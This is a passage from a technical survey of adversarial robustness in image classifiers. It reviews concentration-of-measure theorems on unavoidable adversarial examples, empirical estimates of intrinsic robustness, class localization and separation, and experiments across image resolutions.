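They also proved that a classifier can be accurate and resistant to random noise but still vulnerable to small attacks. In their main model, inputs from two classes fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 2ε apart, and the boundary runs midway between the centres. With d = 10,000 dimensions, ε = 0.05 and inputs spread evenly over each ball, the calculated error rate is below one in a million. Nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the slice through its centre parallel to the boundary, so nearly all inputs are about 0.05 from the boundary. An attack of length 0.1 therefore succeeds on practically every input, while random noise of the same length leaves the error rate below one in a million.

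The attack in this model is not consistent, however, because moving an input by 0.1 towards the other class turns it into a typical member of that class. The fragility comes from how close the classes are, not from a classifier's mistakes. The model therefore explains why testing with noise doesn't reveal fragility, but not why networks mislabel altered photographs that people still recognize.

Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and looked for the shortest successful attack on each image. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations, scaled to a multiple of that attack's length. At least one of these fooled the network on 0.17% of the vulnerable test images at twice the attack's length, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times (medians over nine class pairs). For two ImageNet networks, the figures at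 ten times the length were only 2.5% and 1.4%.

These findings do not conflict with those of Ford and colleagues, because the two groups used noise of very different lengths. Ford and colleagues fixed the noise per coordinate, so its total length grew with √d. Sutton and colleagues fixed the total length as a multiple of the attack. For a flat boundary, the same geometry predicts both results:

| Noise length as a multiple of the distance to the boundary | Chance that one noisy copy crosses, d = 3,072 | Chance that one noisy copy crosses, d = 150,528 |
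|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 10⁻²⁷ | practically 0 |
| 10 | about 1 in 70 million | practically 0 |
| 24 | 1% | below 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 167 | 37% | 1% |

A tester who uses noise only ten times as long as the attack will usually see no errors. If the noise is long enough to cause errors in 1% of noisy copies of an input, the tester can infer that a boundary is nearby and estimate its distance.

The margin between inputs and the boundary matters for the same reason. Sutton and colleagues also studied two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. Typical inputs are then only about 1/√d from the boundary, and random noise changes a fixed share of labels however large d becomes. By direct calculation, noise one-tenth as long as the balls' radius changes about 3% of labels.

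The CIFAR-10 networks were much more sensitive to noise than the table predicts. When the noise was ten times as long as the attack's perturbation, 2,000 random perturbations per image fooled the network on 41% of images. With a flat boundary, they should fool it on about one image in 35,000. One likely reason for the difference is that the attack searched along a single gradient direction for each image, so its length is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. In one example, a network mislabelled 4.15% of the noisy copies of a cat when the noise had length 19.4. A flat boundary with that error rate would be about 0.6 from the image, but the attack's perturbation had length 1.94. A stronger attack might have found the closer error. A boundary that curves towards the image could also explain the difference.

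The two groups disagree about training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to attacks. Sutton and colleagues found that it hardly reduced the share of images vulnerable to attack, and that heavy noise lowered accuracy considerably. Part of the difference may come from how Sutton and colleagues measured vulnerability. They counted an image as vulnerable if any attack of length up to 5 succeeded, so moving the nearest error from a distance of 0.2 to 0.5 would not change their count.

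A network's error rate in noise can predict the distance to an error, but it does not explain why the network makes mistakes in noise. An experiment by Ford and colleagues suggests that limited data contributes. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15 and tested it with the same noise. It labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. The network had an unlimited supply of fresh noise but only a finite set of photographs, so the gap reflects a failure to generalize to new photographs.

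## Theorems that make adversarial examples unavoidable

The sphere bound is one case of a more general argument that hardly depends on the shape of the space. Four papers from 2018 used versions of this argument to prove that no classifier can be robust on certain kinds of data.

### The concentration function

For a given population and way of measuring distance, the concentration function α(ε) is the largest probability that can lie more than ε away from a set whose probability is at least ½. If α(0.1) is 0.001, at least 99.9% of the total probability lies within 0.1 of any such set.

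Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, used this function to derive a high robust error from an ordinary error rate. Let μ be a classifier's standard error, and suppose α(ε₁) < μ.

1. Let F be the set of inputs more than ε₁ away from every error.
2. If F had a probability of ½ or more, the inputs within ε₁ of F would have a probability of at least 1 − α(ε₁), which is greater than 1 − μ. The correctly classified inputs have a total probability of only 1 − μ, so some error would have to lie within ε₁ of F. That contradicts the definition of F.
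3. F therefore has a probability below ½, and more than half of all inputs are within ε₁ of an error.
4. Those inputs form a set with probability above ½, so all but α(ε₂) of the population lies within a further ε₂ of them.

The robust error for perturbations of size ε₁ + ε₂ is therefore at least 1 − α(ε₂). The error rate is the only property of the classifier that the proof uses.

### Populations with strong concentration

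The argument matters when α falls quickly. In a normal Lévy family, a series of spaces of growing dimension d with typical distances scaled to about 1, α(ε) is at most k₁e^(−k₂ε²d) for some constants k₁ and k₂. Robust error then reaches 1 − γ once ε exceeds

(√ln(k₁/μ) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂d).

The necessary perturbation shrinks as 1/√d. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many families for which this holds, including spheres, Gaussian distributions, the unit cube and the set of all permutations of a list.

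Another example is any list of d independent features, where distance is the number of features an attacker changes. A theorem of Michel Talagrand implies that if the attacker can change b features, the robust error is at least 1 − e^(−b²/d)/μ. With 10,000 features and a 1% error rate (μ = 0.01), an attacker who can change 304 features, about 3%, succeeds on at least 99% of inputs. With a million features, changing about 0.3% is enough. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so these figures do not apply to images.

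This theorem uses the error-region definition, so every successful attack ends at an input the classifier gets wrong, and the theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier. Mahloujifar and colleagues also proved a prediction-change version. They sort the labels into two groups, each with a sizeable share of the population. Most inputs lie close to both groups, and therefore close to an input with a different predicted label. This holds even if the classifier never errs.

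### Images generated from Gaussian noise

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a generator, such as a neural network, produces each image from k independent standard normal variables. These latent variables control features such as lighting. The generator is smooth if a step of length t in the latent variables moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

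If a classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, the share of images with a different predicted label within a distance ε is at least

1 − 1.25·e^(−ε²/(2L²)).

At ε = 2L this is 83%. The proof works with the latent variables. For any label, the points with other labels have at least half of the Gaussian probability, so by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality nearly all points are within a few units of a point with another label. By smoothness, a small change in the latent variables makes only a small change in the image.

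The size of this perturbation relative to the image depends on the latent dimension k, not on the number of pixels. The latent vector typically has length √k. If images have the same typical length and L = 1, a perturbation of length 2L is 20% of an image's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues' formula gives a stronger guarantee when there are more classes. The average latent distance to a different class is at most 0.80 with two equally common classes, 0.47 with ten and 0.28 with a thousand. The bound is exact when the boundaries are flat in the latent space, and the average distance is smaller for classifiers with many scattered regions.

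The researchers trained a generator with 100 latent variables on CIFAR-10 and used it to compare the bound with real networks. The bound guarantees that, for a quarter of images, a change of at most 10% of the typical image length is enough to alter the prediction. For a standard network, the change needed was actually 0.59% when the altered image had to come from the generator, and 0.02% when it could be any image. Adversarial training raised these figures to 0.83% and 0.2%.

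These networks were therefore 12 to 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires. Part of the gap may come from a cautious estimate of L. In the latent space, where L does not matter, the gap was only about four- to sixfold.

Another of their theorems shows that some of the remaining fragility to unrestricted changes is avoidable, so geometry alone does not explain all of it. A classifier can first replace its input with the nearest image that the generator could produce, and then label that image. Its labels on generated images stay the same, and the smallest change that alters a prediction is at least half as large as the smallest one that works when attacks must stay among generated images. For the standard network, this would raise the 0.02% to at least 0.29%.

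### Bounded densities on the unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, treated each image as a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, since pixel values run from 0 to 1. They assumed that each class has a probability density on this cube with a finite maximum U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over a tenth of its volume has U = 10.

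Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. At most one class can fail this condition. The probability that the classifier mislabels a random input from the class, or that an attacker can make it do so with an l2 perturbation of length ε, is at least

1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The exponent printed in their theorem is twice as large, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.

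The proof derives concentration in the cube from concentration of the Gaussian distribution. Applying Φ, the standard normal distribution function, to each of d independent standard normal numbers gives a random point spread evenly over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so two Gaussian points 2.5 apart map to points at most 1 apart in the cube. The inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube, so more than 99.3% of the cube lies within a distance of 1 of them. Inputs are safe only in the remaining 0.7%, which can hold at most U × 0.7% of the probability of a class with peak density U.

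When U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of the class is mislabelled or open to attack. On an image with 3,072 colour values, a perturbation of length 1 changes each value by about 0.018 if the attacker spreads it evenly. Two random points in this cube are typically about 23 apart.

The case U = 1 is extreme, though. A density that never exceeds 1 on a cube of volume 1 must equal 1 everywhere, so the class fills the whole cube. A classifier that assigns the class at most half of the cube therefore misclassifies at least half of the class's inputs before any attack. If two classes each fill half of the cube and a perfect classifier exists, U is 2 and the guarantee is 98.6%.

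The guarantee disappears as the class becomes more compact. The table shows this for d = 3,072 and classes that are spread evenly over part of the cube.

| Part of the cube that the class fills | Peak density U | Guaranteed share, ε = 1 (0.018 per value) | Guaranteed share, ε = 5 (0.09 per value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| Half | 2 | 98.6% | nearly 100% |
| A tenth | 10 | 93% | nearly 100% |
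| A hundredth | 100 | 31% | nearly 100% |
| A smaller cube with sides of 0.99 | 3 × 10¹³ | none | nearly 100% |
| A smaller cube with sides of 0.9 | 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ | none | none |
| A smaller cube with sides of 0.5 | 6 × 10⁹²⁴ | none | none |

At ε = 1, the bound gives no guarantee if U is above 145. If a class covers only 99% of the range of each colour value, U is far above this limit, because the 1% losses multiply over 3,072 dimensions. If the class covers half of each range, the bound gives no guarantee until the perturbation reaches about 0.47 per value, which is almost the entire width of the class.

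If images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to each pixel gives the class a positive volume, which makes U finite. But noise of up to 0.01 in either direction around a surface of few dimensions still leaves U at roughly 50^d, which is so large that the bound doesn't apply to any perturbation that fits inside the cube.

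They also showed that a larger d does not by itself make robustness harder. If every pixel of a digit image becomes a 2-by-2 block of identical pixels, d quadruples and the l2 length of each image doubles. The perturbation that would defeat every possible classifier also doubles, because U grows fast enough to cancel the apparent effect of the extra dimensions.

The theorem guarantees almost nothing about whether l-infinity attacks succeed. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over the unit cube and the true class depends only on whether the first coordinate is above ½. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.03 can reach the other class from only 6% of inputs, because changing the other coordinates does not affect the class. Shafahi and colleagues note that examples like this show that their l-infinity bound is close to the best possible.

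### A single measure of spread

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, found a condition that covers the sphere, the cube and smoothly generated images together. It concerns the cost of turning the distribution P of one class into another distribution Q. The Wasserstein distance W₂(Q, P) is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel, and the relative entropy KL(Q‖P) measures how strongly Q differs from P. The condition is that, for every Q,

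W₂(Q, P) ≤ σ√(2·KL(Q‖P)).

The constant σ measures how spread out the class is. For a Gaussian class, it is the largest standard deviation in any direction. For uniform distributions, it is 1/√(d − 1) on the unit sphere and at most 0.4 on the cube. For smoothly generated images, it is at most L.

Suppose that the classifier mislabels a share μ of the class, and let ε\* = σ√(2 ln(1/μ)). For perturbations longer than ε\*, the share of the class that the classifier still labels correctly under attack is at most

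e^(−(ε − ε\*)²/(2σ²)).

The proof compares two parts of the class, the inputs that the classifier mislabels and those more than ε away from any such input. Let s be the share of the second part. The relative entropies of the two parts are ln(1/μ) and ln(1/s). Moving probability from one part to the other requires moving it a distance of at least ε. By the condition, the distance by way of P is at most σ√(2 ln(1/μ)) + σ√(2 ln(1/s)). This sum must therefore be at least ε, so s is at most the value in the formula.

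For a Gaussian class with σ = 1 and a 1% error rate, ε\* is about 3.0, and at most 1% of inputs remain safe from perturbations of length 2ε\*. In 10,000 dimensions, such inputs have a typical length of 100, so a perturbation of length 2ε\* is about 6% of the typical input length.

Dohmatob also states an l-infinity version in which the critical size is smaller by a factor of √d, but it does not hold in general. Suppose the same classifier errs exactly when the first coordinate is above 2.33. In 10,000 dimensions, the stated result implies that at most 1% of inputs are safe when an attacker can move each coordinate by 0.06. But this attacker can raise the error rate only from 1% to about 1.2%.

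Dohmatob's test on handwritten digits also used l-infinity attacks. A network's accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply as the perturbation grew. Almost any explanation of adversarial examples would predict a curve of this shape, so it is little evidence for this one.

### A nearby change is not always a nearby mistake

The four theorems differ in what they count as an adversarial example, and this determines whether they apply to a perfect classifier.

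| Theorem | Condition on the data | Definition | Covers perfect classifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, main version | α(ε) falls quickly | Error region | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with Gaussian latent variables | Prediction change | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on the cube | Corrupted instance | Yes |
| Dohmatob | Transport condition on each class | Corrupted instance | No |

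When a theorem covers perfect classifiers, some or all of its adversarial examples may be inputs whose true class has changed. In the example with the first coordinate, every input is within ½ of the other class, and the perfect classifier correctly changes its output when an attacker moves an input across the class boundary. These theorems limit how far apart classes can be but do not by themselves prove that consistent attacks exist.

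Fawzi and colleagues proved that if two classifiers rarely disagree, most images have a small perturbation that changes both predictions. This is true even of two perfect classifiers, for which any such perturbation changes the true class, so the theorem does not imply that networks make the same mistakes.

Mahloujifar and colleagues' main theorem guarantees mistakes. Dohmatob's does too when the classes do not overlap and the attacker uses only inputs that the class could produce. Both theorems assume that the classifier already makes errors, and neither explains why.

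### What unlimited data would change

None of the four bounds depends on the sample size n, so they hold even for a classifier trained on unlimited data. In the two-Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, a classifier that uses the true class averages could resist attacks that defeat every method trained on a small sample.

As with the sphere bound, lowering the error rate helps only a little. Cutting it from 1% to 0.01% raises Dohmatob's ε\* from 3.0σ to 4.3σ. The bounds of Fawzi et al. and Shafahi et al. do not depend on the error rate.

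Concentration also has a consequence for finite samples, but it concerns attacks that change the training set. Talagrand's theorem applies to a training set because it is a list of independent examples. Suppose that a deterministic learning method mislabels a certain photograph for 1% of random training sets of 50,000 examples. Mahloujifar and colleagues' result implies that an attacker can raise this share to 99% by replacing about 680 examples with other correctly labelled ones. Typical training sets are therefore close to ones that cause the error, but an attacker has to choose the replacements.

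### Would the theorems apply to people?

Schmidt and colleagues object that a bound on every classifier would also apply to human vision. If the theorems explained why networks are fragile, people should be equally fragile on the same pictures, but small perturbations rarely fool them.

Fawzi and colleagues conclude from this that if people really are robust, no smooth generator with a very large number of latent variables can describe natural images. Their own generators, which have 100 latent variables, don't contradict human robustness, because the guaranteed perturbations are as large as 10% of an image's length on CIFAR-10 and 36% on photographs of house numbers. They add that their bounds apply to a perturbation's length, not its visibility, and that some researchers dispute that people are robust.

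Another reply is that a changed prediction need not be a mistake. Applied to people, a prediction-change theorem requires only that most pictures lie near one that a person would label differently. If a small change turns a 3 into an 8 and a person notices, the person's label changes, as the theorem requires, but it is still correct.

This second reply does not work for theorems about mistakes. People sometimes mislabel photographs, so if natural images were concentrated enough, most photographs would lie close to one that people mislabel. Such photographs might exist but be undiscovered, since an attacker can use a network's gradients but not a person's. That possibility is hard to test and a weak basis for an explanation.

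The objection is strongest against the claim that geometry explains why networks are so much easier to fool than people. Both classify the same images, and the bounds depend only weakly on the classifier's error rate and on nothing else about the classifier. The difference must therefore come from how networks classify.

### Later assessments

Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the dataset, the attacker's strength and how perturbations are measured. Dohmatob suggests that the usual rules may give attackers too much freedom, and that more realistic restrictions could lead to less pessimistic results.

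Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examined the theorems' assumptions in 2026. They cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, meaning that most of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as d grows. Such a class has an exponentially high peak density, so the cube bound fails for it. For the image classes they measured, the guaranteed probability was below zero and therefore uninformative. They conclude that high-dimensional geometry alone may be insufficient to explain adversarial vulnerability.

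*From Approximation to Emergence* argues that each theory of deep learning reveals a real mechanism but depends on its own modelling assumptions, and this applies to these theorems too. If an assumption fails, the theorem's bound is no longer guaranteed, but a robust classifier still might not exist, because localized classes can lie close together. Only measurements on real images can narrow the question.

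## Whether image datasets satisfy the theorems' assumptions

The impossibility theorems cover every error region of a given size, so one counterexample shows that they do not apply to a dataset. Suppose a region contains 1% of all images and is far from most of the other 99%. A classifier could make all its errors in that region, so a 1% error rate would not imply that most images are close to an error.

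### A distant region of handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues found a region like this for MNIST using half-spaces, the sets of inputs on one side of a flat boundary. On a sphere, half-spaces cut off the most distant error regions of a given size, and the direction of the boundary makes no difference because the data are spread equally in every direction. Digit images vary far more in some directions than in others, so the researchers placed the boundary perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation and moved it until it cut off 1% of the training images. The region also contained 1% of the test images, and the average l2 distance from the test images to the region was 6.59.

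An ordinary convolutional network misclassified only 0.7% of test images, but the average distance to an error was 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry of the digits required. An adversarially trained network misclassified twice as many images, 1.4%, yet its average distance to an error was about 5.0. A network with more errors could not have been so much more robust if the ordinary network had been at the geometric limit.

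Gilmer and colleagues also drew a half-space along a direction in which digits hardly vary. It held only 0.01% of images, but the average distance to it was 0.084. An MNIST classifier could therefore make rare errors that are close to almost every image or more common errors that are far away, depending on the boundary it learns.

### Searching for the most isolated region

For a standard error of at least α and perturbations of size ε, concentration sets a floor under the robust error:

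h(α, ε) = the smallest probability of E_ε over all regions E with probability at least α,

where E_ε is E together with everything within ε of it. The intrinsic robustness is 1 − h(α, ε), the highest robustness that any classifier with a standard error of at least α could have.

Nobody can calculate h for photographs, because their distribution is unknown and there are too many regions to try. Searching a sample has its own danger. A sufficiently flexible region can wind between the training images and seem isolated, although new images would fall inside it or beside it. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, therefore searched only among simple shapes and checked the result on held-out images. For l-infinity attacks, their error region is everything outside a set of T boxes:

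1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the ones in the densest areas.
2. Sort these into T clusters and draw a box around each.
3. Adjust the share of images kept, so that at least α of the training images lie outside every box and as few others as possible lie within ε of the outside.
4. Count both groups again among the test images.

The last step matters because training and test results can differ. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the expanded region held 13.7% of the training images but 18.1% of the test images. The researchers also tried regions defined by neural networks and found a large gap between training and test results.

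The estimate provably converges to the true h if the number of boxes grows slowly enough relative to the number of images. This guarantee assumes that the search finds the best set of boxes, which clustering may not do. The true h is at most the expanded probability of any region that holds up on test images, but another region may have a smaller expanded probability. Apart from sampling error, the method can therefore overestimate concentration but not underestimate it.

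In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) showed that the earlier estimate was greatly exaggerated. They returned to half-spaces because the distance from any point to a half-space has a simple formula. For l-infinity attacks, the distance from a point x outside the half-space w·x + b ≤ 0 is (w·x + b)/‖w‖₁. A direction w works well if images vary a lot along it relative to its l1 norm. To look for such a direction, they took the principal components of the data, which are the directions of greatest variation, and raised their entries to various powers.

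They checked both methods on Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, for which the correct answer is known. With 5% errors and ε = 1, the floor on robust error is 26.0%. The half-space search gave 26.4% and the box search 89.8%. On images, too, half-spaces gave much lower estimates:

| Dataset | Standard error required (α) | Attack size (l-infinity) | Floor on robust error, boxes | Floor on robust error, half-spaces |
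|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Average brightness shows how a region of photographs can be isolated. Suppose that a classifier errs only on the brightest 5% of images. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, can raise an image's average brightness by at most 0.03, so only images that are already almost bright enough are at risk. If all 3,072 colour values were independent and uniformly distributed, average brightness would have a standard deviation of only 0.005, and a shift of 0.03 would bring almost every image into the region. Photographs vary much more in average brightness because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together.

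### The floor and the best networks

In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their estimates with networks that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the network had a standard error of 12.7% and a robust error of 53.0%, while the box search found a region that grew only from 14.2% to 29.2%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the network's robust error was 10.7% and the estimated minimum was 8.3%, so the network seemed close to the limit. The half-space results show that it seemed close only because the box search missed regions that grow less.

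Robust networks have improved a lot since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that attacks every entry in the same way. The most robust network correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones at ε = 8/255, so the attack raises its error by about 18 percentage points. In the half-space estimate, concentration requires an increase of about one point.

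The improvement is evidence against the concentration claim. Robust accuracy at this ε rose from 47% to 75% on the same dataset, so the geometry of the images cannot have limited the earlier networks to 47%.

Bunzel also compared the accuracy of 41 of the robust CIFAR-10 networks with that of ordinary networks with the same architectures. The robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. They were more robust despite making more mistakes, which is possible only if ordinary networks are far from the limit.

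### Mistakes that a trained classifier would make

The half-space estimates are also weak because they allow a classifier's errors to fall anywhere, including on images that are easy for every trained network. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, proved that for two Gaussian classes, the most isolated region lies on the far side of one class, away from the boundary between them. No sensible learning method would produce a classifier that errs there, because it would misclassify the clearest inputs while classifying the ambiguous ones correctly.

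To exclude such classifiers, they used a dataset in which many people had labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

If 60% of people choose the official label "cat" and 40% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.8. The uncertainty ranges from 0, when everyone chooses the official label, to 2, when everyone chooses the same other label. More than 80% of the images had an uncertainty below 0.1. The images that the leading robust networks misclassified had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23.

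Zhang and Evans then searched only for regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a standard error of 8%, the estimated limit on robust accuracy fell from about 90% to 82%. The best network at that time had a robust accuracy of 66%, so accounting for label uncertainty removed about a third of the gap between the network and the limit. The limit may be higher than 82%, because this search can also miss better regions. Robust accuracy has since reached 75.3%, more than half of the way from 66% to 82%.

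Ambiguous images, which can also mislead people, are a separate explanation from concentration. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports an experiment in which a small group of people labelled the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a leading robust network. They were right about roughly 64% of these on average, so their accuracy on all the attacked images would be about 90% if they would have been right about the other 7,371. In some of the images they got wrong, the attack may have made the picture ambiguous or changed what it shows, and no classifier should be expected to resist such attacks.

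### When a robust classifier can exist

The searches test whether errors must be close to most images. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, instead asked what a population must be like for any robust classifier to exist. Their answer depends on localization. A class is localized at rate ε if all but a share δ of its probability lies in a set S with

Vol(S) ≤ C·e^(−εd),

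where Vol is ordinary volume and C is a constant. They call such classes "concentrated", but "localized", the term that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer, avoids confusion with concentration of measure, which needs widely spread probability.

Localization is necessary. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its edge, and a classifier has robust error of at most δ for l2 perturbations of size ε.

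1. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to one class. An input is safe only if everything within ε of it is also in A. Call the set of safe inputs S.
2. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volume of a shape to the volume of the same shape thickened by ε, implies that Vol(S) is at most (1 − ε)^d·Vol(A). This is less than e^(−εd)·Vol(A).
3. At least one class must have a share of 1 − δ or more of its probability in its safe set, since otherwise the robust error would exceed δ. That class is localized.

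In 3,072 dimensions, even with ε = 0.01, the safe inputs occupy only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of A. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its surface, so even slight robustness requires a class to occupy a tiny part of the space. Finding that a class is localized therefore does not rule out a robust classifier, but it is weak evidence that one exists.

Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues add a condition on separation. If each class has all but δ of its probability in its own set, and at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier labels everything within ε of a class's set as that class, after removing any overlaps.

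Robust classification is possible for some data even on the sphere, where the impossibility theorems seem strongest. In one example, the first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, with all distances in that range equally likely, and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class has an infinite peak density, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. A flat boundary around the first class is robust. In high dimensions, almost all of the second class is far from that boundary, and an attack of size 0.01 succeeds only on the outermost tenth of the first class, which is about 5% of all inputs if the classes are equally common. The theorem that such robust classifiers exist does not provide a way to learn them from data.

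### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the separation between classes in four image datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from a subset of ImageNet's classes). For each training and test image, they found the l-infinity distance to the closest training image with a different label.

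| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. All the distances are more than twice the usual attack size. If whole classes, not only the sampled images, are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class makes no mistakes, even under attacks smaller than r. A nearest-neighbour classifier does this when its sample has no wrong labels and no gaps.

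Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not populations, which is a serious limitation in high dimensions. Suppose that images are spread evenly over a cube with 3,072 dimensions and the label depends only on whether the first colour value is above ½. The two classes touch, yet in a sample of 50,000 the closest pair of images from different classes would typically be about 0.9 apart in l-infinity distance, because two random images almost always differ greatly in at least one of their 3,072 values. A sample can therefore show much stronger separation than CIFAR-10 does, even when the cube theorem fully applies to the population it came from.

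The same problem affects estimates from optimal transport, which pair up nearby images of different classes. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that Bhagoji and colleagues estimated the lowest possible robust error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 this way, and that the estimates were below the errors of the best defences. Such an estimate will be low if the sample contains few close pairs, whether or not the classes touch.

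Separation is also a poor guide to how easy a robust classifier is to learn. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be well separated from every other class and still be closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class. A nearest-neighbour classifier would then misclassify it. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), networks trained on different versions of MNIST had different robust accuracies, even though the distances between classes were the same in each version.

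### The same pictures at higher resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested localization and the effect of dimension together, by shrinking the same high-resolution images to several sizes. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

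To estimate the volume of a class, they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the principal components. The localization rate is

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d,

so e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths. A positive λ that does not shrink as d grows means that the volume falls at least exponentially.

| Dataset | λ at 32×32, average class | λ at 32×32, whole dataset | λ at 96×96, average class | λ at 96×96, whole dataset |
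|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 0.43 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.17 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the mean side length falls from 0.45 to 0.054. The whole dataset is almost as localized as a single class, so most of this localization comes from properties that images share across classes. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, especially at higher resolution, which confines all photographs to a small part of the cube.

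Because of these values, the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for the image classes. A class with localization rate λ has a peak density of at least e^(λd), so the guarantee is positive only if the mean squared change per colour value is above roughly λ/π. At λ = 0.80, this means changing each colour value by about 0.5, half its range. The attacks in the experiments typically changed colour values by 0.01 or less.

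The estimates of λ are rough. A box has zero volume unless it is built from more images than dimensions. VegSeed has only 300 images per class, so the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. Altered copies of 300 photographs lack much of the variety of a real class, so the box may be too small. Even with 30,000 independent photographs, a new one would on average fall outside the box in about two of the 27,648 directions at 96×96. But most of a box is empty, which makes the volume too large. Doubling every side would lower λ by only 0.69, and the theorem would still guarantee nothing for realistic attacks.

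Networks became easier to attack as resolution rose, whereas they should have become harder to attack if localization made images easier to classify robustly. The researchers trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400 and four treatments (no defence, JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training) for each dataset. They measured the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between the lowest and highest resolution, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution fell about sixfold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB.

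The result looks different when the perturbation's total l2 length is the measure. An image with sides of s pixels has 3s² colour values, so the length is √(3s² × mean squared change). Three examples show how the two measures can diverge:

| Dataset and network | Mean squared change, 64×64 | Mean squared change, 400×400 | l2 length, 64×64 | l2 length, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP, no defence | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.29 |
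| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, no defence | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 | 0.16 |

For CLIP, an image encoder pretrained on pictures with captions, the mean squared change falls tenfold while the length almost doubles. The number of colour values grows 39-fold, so the length rises whenever the mean squared change falls by a smaller factor. The length rose for every combination of architecture and treatment on VegSeed and Food-30. On ResynthDB it fell for seven of the sixteen combinations, all seven of which used MobileNet or ResNet-50.

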